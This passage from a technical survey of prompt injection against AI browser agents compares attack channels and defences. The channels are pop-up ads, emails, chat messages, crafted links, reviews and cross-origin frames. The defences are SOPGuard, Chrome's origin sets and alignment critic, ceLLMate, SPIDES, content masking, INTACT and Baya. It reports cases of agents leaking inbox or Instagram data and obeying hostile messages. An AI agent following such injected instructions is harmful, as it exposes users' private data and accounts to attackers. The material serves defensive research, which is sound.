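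How the site sells its advertising space also affects what an advertiser can do. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of attacks on training data, explains that automated exchanges let any buyer put content on a publisher's pages without the publisher's direct approval. The publisher has more control over banners it sells itself and over native advertisements, which imitate the site's own articles. Somebody at the site has probably looked at a native advertisement. But if the site's server delivers it as part of the page, no frame shows an agent that an outsider wrote it, so a native advertiser is in much the same position as a marketplace seller.

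### Emails, chat messages and the VPI puzzle

An email sender doesn't need an account on the site where the user reads the message. The email appears on a legitimate page, in the mail provider's origin, next to private messages and login codes. Other users can see a Reddit comment and may report it, but usually only the recipient sees an email. The sender can also choose the victim and write about what that person is likely to be doing.

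Email headers give defenders an advantage because, as Zverev and colleagues note, software that reads an email directly can use them to check whether the sender is genuine and trustworthy. But a browser agent sees only the finished page, where the sender's name is just text unless the mail site labels the message for it.

Messages can also carry visual prompt injection (VPI), which displays the hostile instruction openly on the screen. *WAInjectBench* (Liu and colleagues) attributes this attack to a malicious user in its table but to the site's owner in its text. The original paper, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), states that the attack doesn't require anyone to break into the platform. The attacker uses legitimate content, such as a shop page on Amazon or an email. The text of *WAInjectBench* is therefore wrong about the owner, and its table is closer.

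Cao and colleagues built 306 test pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and the chat service Messenger. The term "malicious user" fits only the emails and chat messages, which make up 22.5% of the cases. In the rest, the instruction arrives in a pop-up advertisement on one of the other three sites, so the attacker is an advertiser. A figure caption in the paper calls the imitated platform "potentially compromised", but the attack doesn't depend on that. It is most accurate to count the pop-ups under advertisers and the emails and chat messages under message senders.

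The split matters because agents responded very differently to the two channels. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded in full:

| Agent | Pop-up on Amazon | Chat message | Email |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's Computer Use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Anthropic's Computer Use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser Use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
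| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The first agent obeyed about half of the hostile messages, although its pop-up results alone would make it look safe. Browser Use shows the opposite pattern. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's added defences for Computer Use's lower pop-up rates. This is plausible, but the two frameworks ran different test cases, so the comparison isn't exact. All of these models are also now old.

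The user's request also made a large difference. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when asked to reply to emails, but in only 17% when asked just to summarise them. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something looks more natural to an agent that is already writing messages. A harness that blocks purchases when the user only wants a summary could also block sending messages.

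### Crafted links

An attacker can put hostile text in the address of a link, as in some of the *WASP* attacks. The site that the link opens may be legitimate, and the attacker doesn't need an account or advertising space there. Iqbal cites an October 2025 report on Comet by the security company LayerX, in which crafted links caused an agent to send out email and calendar data.

Checking the domain doesn't help here, because the domain can be genuine. A harness would have to treat the rest of the address as text from whoever supplied the link and keep it away from the model unless the user typed it.

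## Trust boundaries between websites

Judging every sentence on a page is hard, so a harness might trust or distrust each website as a whole. Browsers already separate sites by origin, which an attacker can't fake. Text on the headphone marketplace could then influence what the agent does there but not what it does on the bank's site.

The same-origin policy enforces something like this for scripts. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* calls the page that holds some data the source, $w_s$, and the page that might receive it the sink, $w_k$. With $o(w)$ for a page's origin, a script on the sink can read the source's data only if

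$$o(w_k) = o(w_s).$$

The same-origin policy doesn't restrict what users do themselves. If a user chooses to copy a bank balance into a forum post, the browser allows it. An agent moves data automatically, as a script does, but the browser treats its clicks and typing as the user's own. Many agents also keep earlier pages in their history, so the bank balance may still be available to the model when the agent reaches the forum. If the forum page contains an injection, the injected text can instruct the agent to post the balance, which the policy would have stopped a script on that page from reading.

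Data can also pass between sites by accident. In one test, the researchers embedded a private page, such as an email inbox, as a frame in another site's page. They then asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the whole page and put the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied the private data in every run. It never copied private data when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

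### What seven browsers let their agents do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built small test sites on two domains, asked each agent what it could see in frames and tabs, and then asked it to type into forms. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages.

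| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Reads a password shown as dots | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | After asking to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
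| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with CoPilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "no" means the agent didn't do something, which doesn't prove that it couldn't. Firefox's limits are built into the browser, which sends the model only the outer page's text, and only when the user presses a button. The source of the limit is less clear for Atlas without Agent Mode. In early tests, its summaries sometimes included text from frames, but later ones didn't, so the limit may come from the model's training. An injection might get around such a limit.

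An attacker who wants to steal data across origins needs an agent that can read one site's content and send it to another. CoPilot could read other tabs freely but couldn't type, which rules out the simplest version of the attack. Atlas in Agent Mode could do both. In the demonstration, a malicious page contained a frame from another origin and an instruction to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter the summary in a form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instruction, and the form submitted automatically.

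The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking data from the page around it. This version is probably more serious. A malicious page usually can't load another site's private data in a frame, because the site blocks framing or the browser withholds the user's login cookies. But a shop's page showing the user's name and basket may well contain an advertiser's frame.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same conditions. The researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them, but they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. When the user told each agent to do whatever the page said, Atlas obeyed and the other three refused. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study is therefore better evidence of what a successful injection could reach than of how often one would succeed.

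Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, can run its own JavaScript in any page it has access to, including frames from other origins, so a successful prompt injection could give an attacker nearly as much power as a script on the victim's site. Atlas, Gemini and Comet mixed information from different sites in their chat history. Without any prompt injection, a phishing page could leave a false phone number for the user's bank there, and the agent might repeat it weeks later.

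These products change quickly. Gemini couldn't have completed the attack before late January 2026, when Google gave it the ability to type on pages. According to the University of Washington project page, last updated in April, Brave, Google and Microsoft had sent thoughtful responses. In June, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* reported that Atlas and Comet still leaked data across origins. OpenAI announced in March that it would combine Atlas with the ChatGPT application and Codex, its coding tool, and shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026. The Atlas results don't show how the combined application handles origins.

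### Four trust zones

Frames and tabs are only some of the routes by which an agent moves data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a post by a security company, divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- The chat context contains the conversation, the agent's loop and its local state.
- Third-party servers run the model, so whatever the model reads leaves the user's computer.
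- Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's websites and documents.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and the post lists four ways this can go wrong. Untrusted text or private data from a site can enter the chat context. Data from the chat context can change something on a site or be sent out in an external request. An attacker usually combines several of these. Untrusted text and an outgoing request are enough to leak the conversation, and if the agent also has a tool that fetches private data, the attacker can steal data from the user's other accounts.

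Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several products, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. In one attack, a malicious page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

The company proposes that the harness keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent can make any request. If it contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin. If it contains more than one, the agent can't make any requests, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model. Under this rule, the agent could read the marketplace's reviews and buy the headphones, but a user who wanted it to compare two shops would have to complete the purchase by hand.

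None of these zones helps if the attacker can forge the user's request. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues consider a site owner whose page exploits a bug in the browser process that displays it. The attacker can then use that process to send the agent a message that looks like an instruction the user typed. The two open-source browsers and seven extensions they examined were all vulnerable. In the formula for the agent's loop, this attacker changes $p_u$ instead of $o_t$, so a defence that relies on the user's request would fail too. From 2023 to 2025, Chrome had on average at least one bug every two months that could be used for this attack. Browser makers fix such bugs, but Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers get security updates weeks or months late.

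### Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for Chrome allows an agent to use several sites in one task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins that Chrome would keep for each task. The agent could read pages from origins in the read-only set, and could also click and type on pages from those in the read-writable set. For the task of buying headphones, the marketplace would be read-writable, a review site might be read-only, and the bank would be in neither set. Chrome wouldn't show the model frames from any other origin, which would hide most advertisements.

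In Chrome, the main model proposes origins, and a gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function doesn't receive web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly, though it might still influence what the main model proposes. Chrome also restricts URLs written by the model to known public ones, because a URL can carry stolen data.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content, and it rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. The critic could therefore stop the agent from deleting an account during a shopping task, even if the account was on a writable site, where the origin sets would allow the deletion. Parker doesn't say whether the metadata includes the text that the agent is about to type. Without that text, the critic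 might approve a public reply that contains the user's home address.

In this design, Google's software decides which sites to trust based on their relevance to the user's task. But a dishonest site can be relevant, such as a fake shop that the user asks to buy from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that decision resists malicious input.

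The first version tracked only the read-writable set. About two months after Google announced it, Gemini still read frames from other origins in the University of Washington tests. Google may not have added the read-only filter yet, or the gating function may have classified the test frames as relevant.

### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, the defence in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, follows the data instead of predicting which sites a task needs. When the agent reads something, SOPGuard labels it with the page's origin. When the model uses that data to write new text, the labels carry over. If $L(d)$ is the set of origins whose data went into some text $d$, the agent can write $d$ on the sink page without asking only if

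$$L(d) \subseteq \{o(w_k)\}.$$

If an action fails SOPGuard's check, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user. Copying a product name from a marketplace listing into the marketplace's own search box passes, but typing a bank balance into a marketplace form doesn't.

The harness compares addresses and the user decides about each exception, so nobody has to judge whether a site is trustworthy. The comparison is strict, and www.example.com and example.com count as different origins. A marketplace that keeps its checkout on a separate subdomain could trigger warnings during an ordinary purchase.

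SOPGuard stopped every cross-origin leak in the researchers' own tests and increased running time by about 2% to 6%. In practice, its protection depends on how users respond to its warnings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent permission requests make them less careful.

### ceLLMate

A harness can also limit what the agent does on each site. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) do this in *ceLLMate* by filtering the HTTP requests that the browser sends. Requests are easier to interpret than clicks, because a site normally uses one kind of request to show the basket and another to place an order. A rule about clicks would be hard to write, because the same spot on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking a single route to a site doesn't work well either. When they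 stopped an agent from going directly to a site, it got there through a search engine.

The system works in five steps:

1. The site's developers publish an agent sitemap, a file that lists what each security-relevant request does.
2. The developers, or a trusted third party such as a company's administrator, write policies for those actions. One policy might allow orders up to a chosen amount.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the sites and the fewest policies that the task needs. It receives only the user's request and the policies, so a web page can't influence it.
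4. The user checks the selection and confirms it.
5. A browser extension then allows or blocks each request. The permissions stay the same until the user changes them.

For the headphone purchase, the selected policies would let the agent view the marketplace and place an order for up to $80, but not post a comment or use the bank. A spending limit alone would still let the agent order twice, so the system can also count orders.

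The developers say what each request does, the model decides which actions the task needs, and the user approves the result. The model relies mainly on the wording of the user's request, so "Purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions because it doesn't name a site. The best models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time. The work required of websites may be a bigger obstacle. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of GitLab's project functions, and someone would have to update it whenever GitLab changed those functions. Actions missing from a sitemap get no extra protection.

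The system also doesn't track where data comes from. If the task requires posting a comment, the system checks whether the agent may post one, but not whether the comment contains private information.

### Lists of trusted sites

In SPIDES, the system by Zverev and colleagues, the user lists the trusted origins. The user can base this list on a reputation database, such as the one run by the security company Cisco Talos, or on their own experience of the sites. Zverev and colleagues also assume that the user has accounts only on listed sites.

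Mistakes in the list can harm the user. If the user forgets to add their bank, SPIDES treats the balance as public. It also does not treat a transfer as an action on the user's account, so an agent that has read a hostile page could submit one without approval. If the user adds a malicious site, its operator can mark hostile text as trusted.

Some vendors keep lists of sites where an agent could do serious harm. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks, and Google Chrome asks the user before its own agent opens one. These lists don't depend on a site's reputation, since even an honest bank belongs on one. They would still limit the harm if an attacker took over a well-known shop and tried to send the agent to a bank.

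### The marketplace under each attacker

Suppose the user has asked the agent to buy headphones and is logged in to the bank in another tab.

If a criminal runs the marketplace and wants the user's bank details, all three of the newer mechanisms help. Chrome's origin sets and ceLLMate should keep the agent away from the bank, because the task doesn't involve it. SOPGuard would let the agent open the bank's page, but would prompt the user before the agent typed anything from there into the marketplace. If the user had also told the agent to check the bank balance first, the bank would be relevant to the task. Chrome's sets would then let the agent read the balance and type on the marketplace, while SOPGuard would still prompt the user before the agent typed the balance there.

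SOPGuard also has a gap, because it checks only actions that write data. It would warn about a transfer to the criminal, since the account number came from the marketplace, but probably not about a click on the bank's "cancel card" button.

An advertiser's content confined to a frame has a different origin from the marketplace. Chrome could hide the frame from the model, and SOPGuard would ask before the agent entered the user's marketplace details in the frame. Neither protection applies if the advertiser's script runs in the main page, because it then shares the marketplace's origin.

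A hostile reviewer can attack the user within a single site. Suppose the review leads the agent to post the user's delivery address in a public reply on the marketplace. The address and the reply have the same origin, so SOPGuard's condition holds and the user gets no warning. The marketplace is also in Chrome's writable set, which leaves the decision to the critic. ceLLMate would block the reply, because buying headphones doesn't require posting. But if the user had asked the agent to answer another customer's question, posting would be allowed and the answer could include the address.

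Trail of Bits carried out a similar attack with an Instagram direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages. If the agent could type on the page, it could send them to the attacker through Instagram's own chat.

A hacked marketplace's good reputation helps an attacker only against defences that rely on reputation, such as a list of trusted sites. SOPGuard ignores a site's reputation, so it protects the bank's data equally well from a hacked marketplace and from one that a criminal built. The SOPGuard paper treats hacked and malicious sites as equivalent for simplicity, as Liu and colleagues did, and this simplification works for this defence.

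ceLLMate would also do fairly well here. The intruder could rewrite the marketplace's sitemap, because the site hosts the file itself. But the bank's sitemap is on the bank's own site, and the user hasn't approved any action there. Most of the damage would stay on the marketplace, where the intruder has the user's data already.

### Whether the agent needs a same-origin policy

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users. They tested both claims on imitation websites, with five models and five runs for each.

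In a test of whether the policy is sufficient, a hostile direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard gave no warning in any of the 25 runs, and the address became public every time. This shows that SOPGuard has no rule against the leak, but not that every model would obey such a message, because the test software carried out the attacker's actions in place of the model's choice as soon as the message reached it. The Instagram attack shows that real agents do obey such messages, so the first claim seems correct.

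SPIDES prevented the leak in all 25 runs. It let the agent type the email address into the profile because both were on the same site. But it required approval for the click that would save the change, because the agent had read an untrusted message. To apply that rule, the harness must identify which parts of the page the operator vouches for, which it can't do from the page's origin.

The second claim, that the policy isn't necessary, is based on ordinary tasks that involve several sites. Of the 56 harmless tasks in the test, 22 required moving data between origins. In one, the agent had to check a discount on a speaker by looking up its normal price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs because the agent carried the product's name from one site to the other. SPIDES asked in only four. SOPGuard's warnings didn't protect the user from anything, since the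 name wasn't private and the user had requested the comparison.

However, that example favours SPIDES. Across all completed tasks, SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times on average, about eight times as often as SOPGuard (0.22). But SPIDES stops far more attacks, since more than half of those in the test succeeded against SOPGuard. When the researchers added approvals to the other defences until they gave the same guarantees as SPIDES, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with few interruptions. The tests assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request.

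SPIDES doesn't require approval for every transfer between sites, but it still needs the browser's same-origin policy to keep a hostile frame's code away from the rest of the page. It also uses origins to record who may read private data, so it can't distinguish different readers on the same site. On the social network, it couldn't distinguish the recovery email, which was for the user alone, from the profile, which was open to everyone.

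## Trust boundaries within a single page

The price, the "Buy" button and the customer review on the headphone marketplace all come from one origin. Zverev and colleagues point out that this leaves two bad options for a harness that can only trust or distrust whole origins. If it trusts the marketplace, a crafted review can trigger a purchase. If it distrusts the marketplace, it has to ask the user about every purchase, even when no stranger's text influenced it.

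An attacker who can only post content depends on trusted and untrusted content sharing a page. To stop that attacker, a harness has to determine which elements of the page to trust and what the agent may do with the others. Four systems from 2026 handle this differently. Untrusted Content Masking and SPIDES rely on labels that the site's owner writes. INTACT, built by Iqbal, records which party's script wrote each element. Baya, built by Chow and colleagues, doesn't label content and instead fixes the agent's operations before any content arrives.

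### Masking what the owner can't vouch for

In Untrusted Content Masking, the site owner adds a trust label to each element it can't vouch for. Nikolić and colleagues apply this rule even to text that the owner's server fetched and delivered. On the marketplace, the labels would cover reviews and outside sellers' listings.

Before the agent sees the page, a script replaces each labelled element with a placeholder showing only a name and number, such as "merchant-name:3". The script also masks labelled elements that appear later. The agent still sees the page's layout and can click placeholders that work as buttons or links.

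If the agent needs information about a masked element, it queries a second, isolated model. The agent names the element, writes a question in ordinary language and picks the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list. The second model reads the element and answers. The harness passes the answer to the agent only if it fits the chosen type, and it discards the second model's reasoning.

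To decide whether the headphones have good reviews, the agent could ask the second model whether each review is positive. A hostile review might contain instructions to send the agent to another website, but a "yes" or "no" can't contain a web address, so the review can at most cause a wrong answer. An agent could still rebuild hidden text by asking about it letter by letter, so the harness allows only five questions about each element and ten options in each list.

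Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site to label GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. A CSS selector is a pattern that picks out all elements of one kind, such as every comment, so the site's owner doesn't have to label comments one by one.

They tested the system with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, and half of the tasks required masked content. The three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. With masking, the median task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much, depending on the model and on whether the task needed masked content. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

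On a working copy of GitLab, the models gave up on four of 41 kinds of task because the answer was free text, such as the name of a project's top contributor. After the agent gives up, the harness can let the second model return text, but the user has to approve each piece first. This raised the completion rate to that of an undefended agent, but it makes security depend on the user noticing a hostile answer.

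### Attacks on the masking system

For the security test, Nikolić and colleagues took the 12 GitLab goals from *WASP*, such as deleting a project. The original attacks no longer worked against recent models, so the team strengthened them. In *WASP*, an agent could comment on an issue without reading its description, which contained the injection, so they made the right comment depend on the description. They also gave the issues more plausible titles and had another model rewrite failed attacks.

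Against Claude Sonnet 4, the strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. A better attacker could raise the first two rates, but the 0% follows from the design, at least for control-flow hijacking, because the hostile text never reaches the model that acts. The agent still completed all of its ordinary tasks, which may be the more useful finding.

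Outcome manipulation remains possible because the second model can give a wrong answer of the right type. Nikolić and colleagues looked for ways to exploit this on GitLab, assuming that the attacker could choose every answer. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent goes down the list, asks the second model whether each one is "dotfiles", and stops at the first "yes". If the attacker has planted a project higher in the list and can make the second model answer "yes" for it, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

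This attack is harder than an ordinary injection because the attacker has to guess the user's task, place a project in the list and mislead the second model using only the project's name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

A hostile reviewer has less influence over a summary of many reviews, because the second model reads each review separately. If one review contains an instruction to call the others positive, the model doesn't see it when reading the others. The attacker would have to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

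### Missing and mistaken labels

Most owners haven't labelled their pages, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the selectors. Showing the model the original page would expose it to the same injections, so they first replaced all the text with a note of its length and disguised web addresses and image references. They then gave the model the remaining structure, along with a short description of the site and examples of the kinds of content outsiders write there.

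They compared the result with their own labels, counting each kind of element once. These are shares of all the kinds that the researchers or the model labelled as untrusted:

| Site | Masked correctly | Masked unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

On GitLab, the model missed about a tenth of the kinds of element it should have masked ($8.5 / 80.9 \approx 0.105$), although Nikolić and colleagues describe the misses as consistently low. An attacker who can post in any of the missed elements can show the agent unmasked text.

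They also measured the effect of a single wrong label. When they marked the GitLab issue description, which contained the attacks, as trusted, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%. That is too close to the 8% for a warning in the prompt to distinguish the two, given margins of error of 5 and 8 percentage points respectively. The researchers suggest that the rate stayed low because the agent's own prompt still included a warning about malicious content.

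The 6% is also specific to a model that resisted most of these attacks without any defence. Under the worst-case assumption about the model, an attacker who can write in the mislabelled element controls the agent. With the element mislabelled, the guarantee no longer holds, and the success rate again depends on the model.

Iqbal objects that using a language model to infer labels makes a defence rely on the model's judgment again, which it should avoid. He makes the same objection to Prismata, another 2026 system, in which a model uses cues in the markup to infer whether the site's developer, its users or an outside party wrote each element. The objection is only partly fair to Untrusted Content Masking. The model that writes the selectors can make mistakes, but a reviewer can't manipulate it into making one, because it never sees the review.

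His other objection also applies to labels written by people. Third-party scripts add and change elements while the page is running, and the page's owner often doesn't know what they will write. An owner can easily label a review section it designed, but not a button that an advertising script will insert next week.

### How SPIDES decides what to hide

SPIDES gives each element a label with two parts, $(I, R)$. The integrity label $I$ is Trusted if the operator vouches for the element and Untrusted otherwise. The set $R$ lists who may read the element, and can include the user and any number of origins. For public content, $R$ contains everyone.

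The harness keeps a label of the same form, $(I_{\text{ctx}}, R_{\text{ctx}})$, for everything the model has read during the task. This starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides an element behind a numbered variable if showing it would make the model's label stricter, which happens when

$$(I_{\text{ctx}} = \text{Trusted} \;\wedge\; I = \text{Untrusted}) \;\vee\; R_{\text{ctx}} \not\subseteq R.$$

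The part before the "or" sign keeps a stranger's text away from a model that has so far read only trusted text, and the part after it hides private information from a model that has read only public information.

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shop page for £79 earphones called Aurora Buds. The page also shows the last digits of the user's saved card and a customer's review containing an injected instruction to send an email. The page's owner labels the section as trusted, the review's text as untrusted, and the card digits as readable only by the user and the shop.

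| Element | Integrity | Who may read it | At first | After the model asks for the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Trusted | Everyone | Shown | Shown |
| Text of the review | Untrusted | Everyone | Hidden | Hidden |
| Saved card digits | Trusted | User and shop | Hidden | Shown |

At first, the model sees the product, the price and two variables. If it requests the card digits, the harness shrinks $R_{\text{ctx}}$ from everyone to the user and the shop. The integrity part stays at Trusted because the operator vouches for the card information, so the agent can still order the earphones without asking the user.

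If the model also requests the review, its label becomes Untrusted. From then on, the harness prompts the user before the agent clicks "Buy". It also prompts the user before the agent types anything into another site's form, since that site isn't among the permitted readers. The agent can still type into the shop's own form, as long as it doesn't submit the form.

The list of readers restricts the agent only after it has read something untrusted. Before that, SPIDES would let the agent type the card digits into another site, on the grounds that no attacker could have influenced the decision. This avoids many unnecessary questions, but it doesn't protect the user if the model makes such a mistake by itself.

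SPIDES also has a second model that reads hidden text. Unlike the one in Untrusted Content Masking, it can write free text, but its output goes into another variable that the main model can't see. The agent could have it summarise the reviews, then pass the summary to the user without reading it.

That wouldn't be enough for a user who wants the headphones only if the reviews are good, because the agent would have to reveal the verdict before it could decide. SPIDES would then ask the user to approve the purchase. Untrusted Content Masking would let the agent buy based on a few "yes" answers, some of which an attacker may have influenced. In tests of SPIDES, agents revealed between 1.1 and 2.7 hidden values per task on average, so this choice between convenience and protection comes up often.

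The agent reads the browser's accessibility outline, which leaves out some elements and moves their text into the element around them. A simple conversion from page to outline could therefore give a review the trusted label of its surrounding paragraph. Zverev and colleagues changed the software that produces the outline so that it records a label for every stretch of text. Text from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels.

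### When an element has no label

An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If no labelled element contains it, and the site is on the user's trusted list, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. Zverev and colleagues chose sparse labels to reduce owners' work. Untrusted Content Masking has a similar default, since it hides only what someone has marked.

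This default fails silently. If the marketplace adds a section for customers' questions and forgets to label it, the agent works as before but treats strangers' questions as the operator's words, and nobody complains until an attacker uses the gap. A label that is too strict causes visible trouble, such as extra requests for approval, so the owner is likely to hear about it.

The opposite default, hiding unlabeled content, would make a site with no labels hard to use, because the harness would also hide the price and the "Buy" button. Removing the site from the trusted list doesn't help, because SPIDES doesn't protect the user's private data on unlisted sites. Most shops today are probably honest and have never heard of SPIDES, so they fit neither category.

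An owner who adopts the labels can reverse the default. Because an element's label passes down to the elements inside it, the owner can mark the whole page as untrusted and then mark as trusted only the parts they vouch for. A section the owner forgot to label would then stay hidden. This wouldn't help with a third-party script that writes inside a trusted part.

Opinions differ on how quickly site owners will adopt labels. Zverev and colleagues compare labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Nikolić and colleagues note that OpenAI asked site owners to add such information so that ChatGPT Atlas could use their pages more reliably. Iqbal is more pessimistic because sites have been slow to adopt even established security features, such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site restrict the scripts its pages run. His view seems more likely to hold for the restaurants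 and garages whose sites nobody maintains.

### Planning one element at a time

INTACT uses Iqbal's script tracing to identify third-party elements, so it needs no labels from the site owner. It then limits what each element can make the agent do, regardless of who wrote it.

A conventional planner reads the whole page at once, so text in one place can make the agent act on something in another. INTACT prevents this as follows:

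1. It cuts the page's markup into chunks of about 1,500 characters and asks a model which ones the task needs. If several qualify, another call picks the best.
2. It shows the model the elements of that chunk one at a time. For each, the model decides whether to click, type, select or do nothing.
3. The harness attaches each decision to the element that the model was looking at, so the model can't name a different one.
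4. The harness rejects any action that the element doesn't support. It won't click a plain paragraph, for example, whatever the paragraph says.
5. It asks the user before it acts on any third-party element.

The model also receives the user's request and a short log of earlier decisions, without any text from the page. In a search for paper towels on the Sam's Club website, the model reached a button labelled "Search". The log showed that the agent had typed into a field of the same form two elements earlier, which was enough for the model to decide to click.

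To test this, Iqbal instructed a model to obey any injection it met, and inserted one attack into each of 1,091 saved copies of real pages. He placed the attacks in parts of the page that INTACT had visited during the same task without an attack. Some asked the agent to act on another element, such as a link. The others asked it to copy text from the page into the attacker's own field. These are the attacks that affected each planner's plan:

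| What the attack asked for | Conventional planner | INTACT |
|---|---:|---:|
| An action on another element | 404 of 545 (74.1%) | 8 of 545 (1.5%) |
| Page text typed into the attacker's field | 393 of 546 (72.0%) | 132 of 546 (24.2%) |
| All attacks | 797 of 1,091 (73.1%) | 140 of 1,091 (12.8%) |

The conventional planner's resistance was mostly luck. Iqbal reran 20 attacks that the planner had not followed, twice each, and it followed 18 of them at least once.

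INTACT never copied the requested text into the attacker's field, because the model couldn't see that text when deciding what to do with the field. In one case, it guessed a word of the text. In most of the 132 cases, it planned to click a "Continue" button that the attacker had added to look like the next step of a form. The harness would have stopped all of these steps to ask the user.

A request for consent protects users only if they read it. Even without an attack, INTACT would have asked about third-party elements in 112 of the 1,091 tasks. In 58 of those, the element belonged to a cookie or consent dialog. People who routinely approve cookie dialogs may well approve an attacker's "Continue" button too.

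Isolation also makes some tasks impossible. INTACT can't compare values in different elements, so it can't find the cheapest pair of headphones on a page. It would also struggle to make a purchase depend on the reviews, since the decision about the "Buy" button doesn't use their text.

A model judged only the conventional plan suitable in 3.7% of tasks, which were counted as cases where isolation lost functionality. That figure is uncertain because the same model wrote and judged the plans, nobody carried them out, and the verdict was inconclusive for roughly a third of each planner's plans. INTACT also took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

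When an attacker can only post content, the larger problem is that INTACT treats reviews as the site's own content. Isolation would still stop a review from steering the agent to the "Buy" button. But if the site lets reviewers post links, the model might click one whose text contains an instruction to click it, and the harness wouldn't ask the user first. Iqbal tested notes and fields from third parties, not users' posts, so his 12.8% figure doesn't cover this case.

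Owner labels can cover the review but are likely to miss the button from next week's advertising script. INTACT's recorded authorship catches that button but misses the review, so a harness could use both methods and distrust any element that either one flags. Iqbal proposes his records as a basis for other defences, but neither he nor Nikolić and colleagues tested the two methods together.

### Fixing the program before reading the page

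Baya treats everything a site returns as data, so it doesn't need to distinguish trusted elements from untrusted ones. Untrusted text can fill in values and determine which branch of a program runs, but it can't add new operations.

Before any user gives Baya a task, someone has to build what Chow and colleagues call a Trusted Website API, a documented list of what the agent can do on that site. Each entry specifies an operation's inputs and outputs, what must be true before the agent uses it, what it changes and which errors it can produce. Searching for a product would be one entry and adding it to the basket another. Some entries call the site's own programming interface, but others run a fixed series of clicks because sites often have functions that programs can't call directly. In the tests, the forum's programming interface had only 16 operations, enough for a third of the forum's tasks.

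When a task arrives, a coding agent with no network access reads the user's request and searches the list. It writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses. A separate process, which has the user's credentials, then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the coding agent, which never sees the page, receives a restricted error message and can try again up to three times.

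For the conditional headphone purchase, the program could fetch the reviews, use a model to judge whether they are good, and place the order if the model returns yes. That model can't use any tools and returns only a value to the program, so a hostile review couldn't make the program change the user's delivery address. The review might still change the answer from no to yes, which Chow and colleagues count as outcome manipulation and leave out of scope. Such model calls were rare, occurring in 11 of 627 programs.

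Chow and colleagues ran Baya with three models on 581 tasks, on copies of GitLab, a forum, and a shop and its administration pages. Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only a browser and 66.7% for one that could also use the operations on Baya's list. A safer design that also completes more tasks is unusual. The researchers suggest that Baya did better because focused operations are easier to use than clicks and because models are good at writing complete programs.

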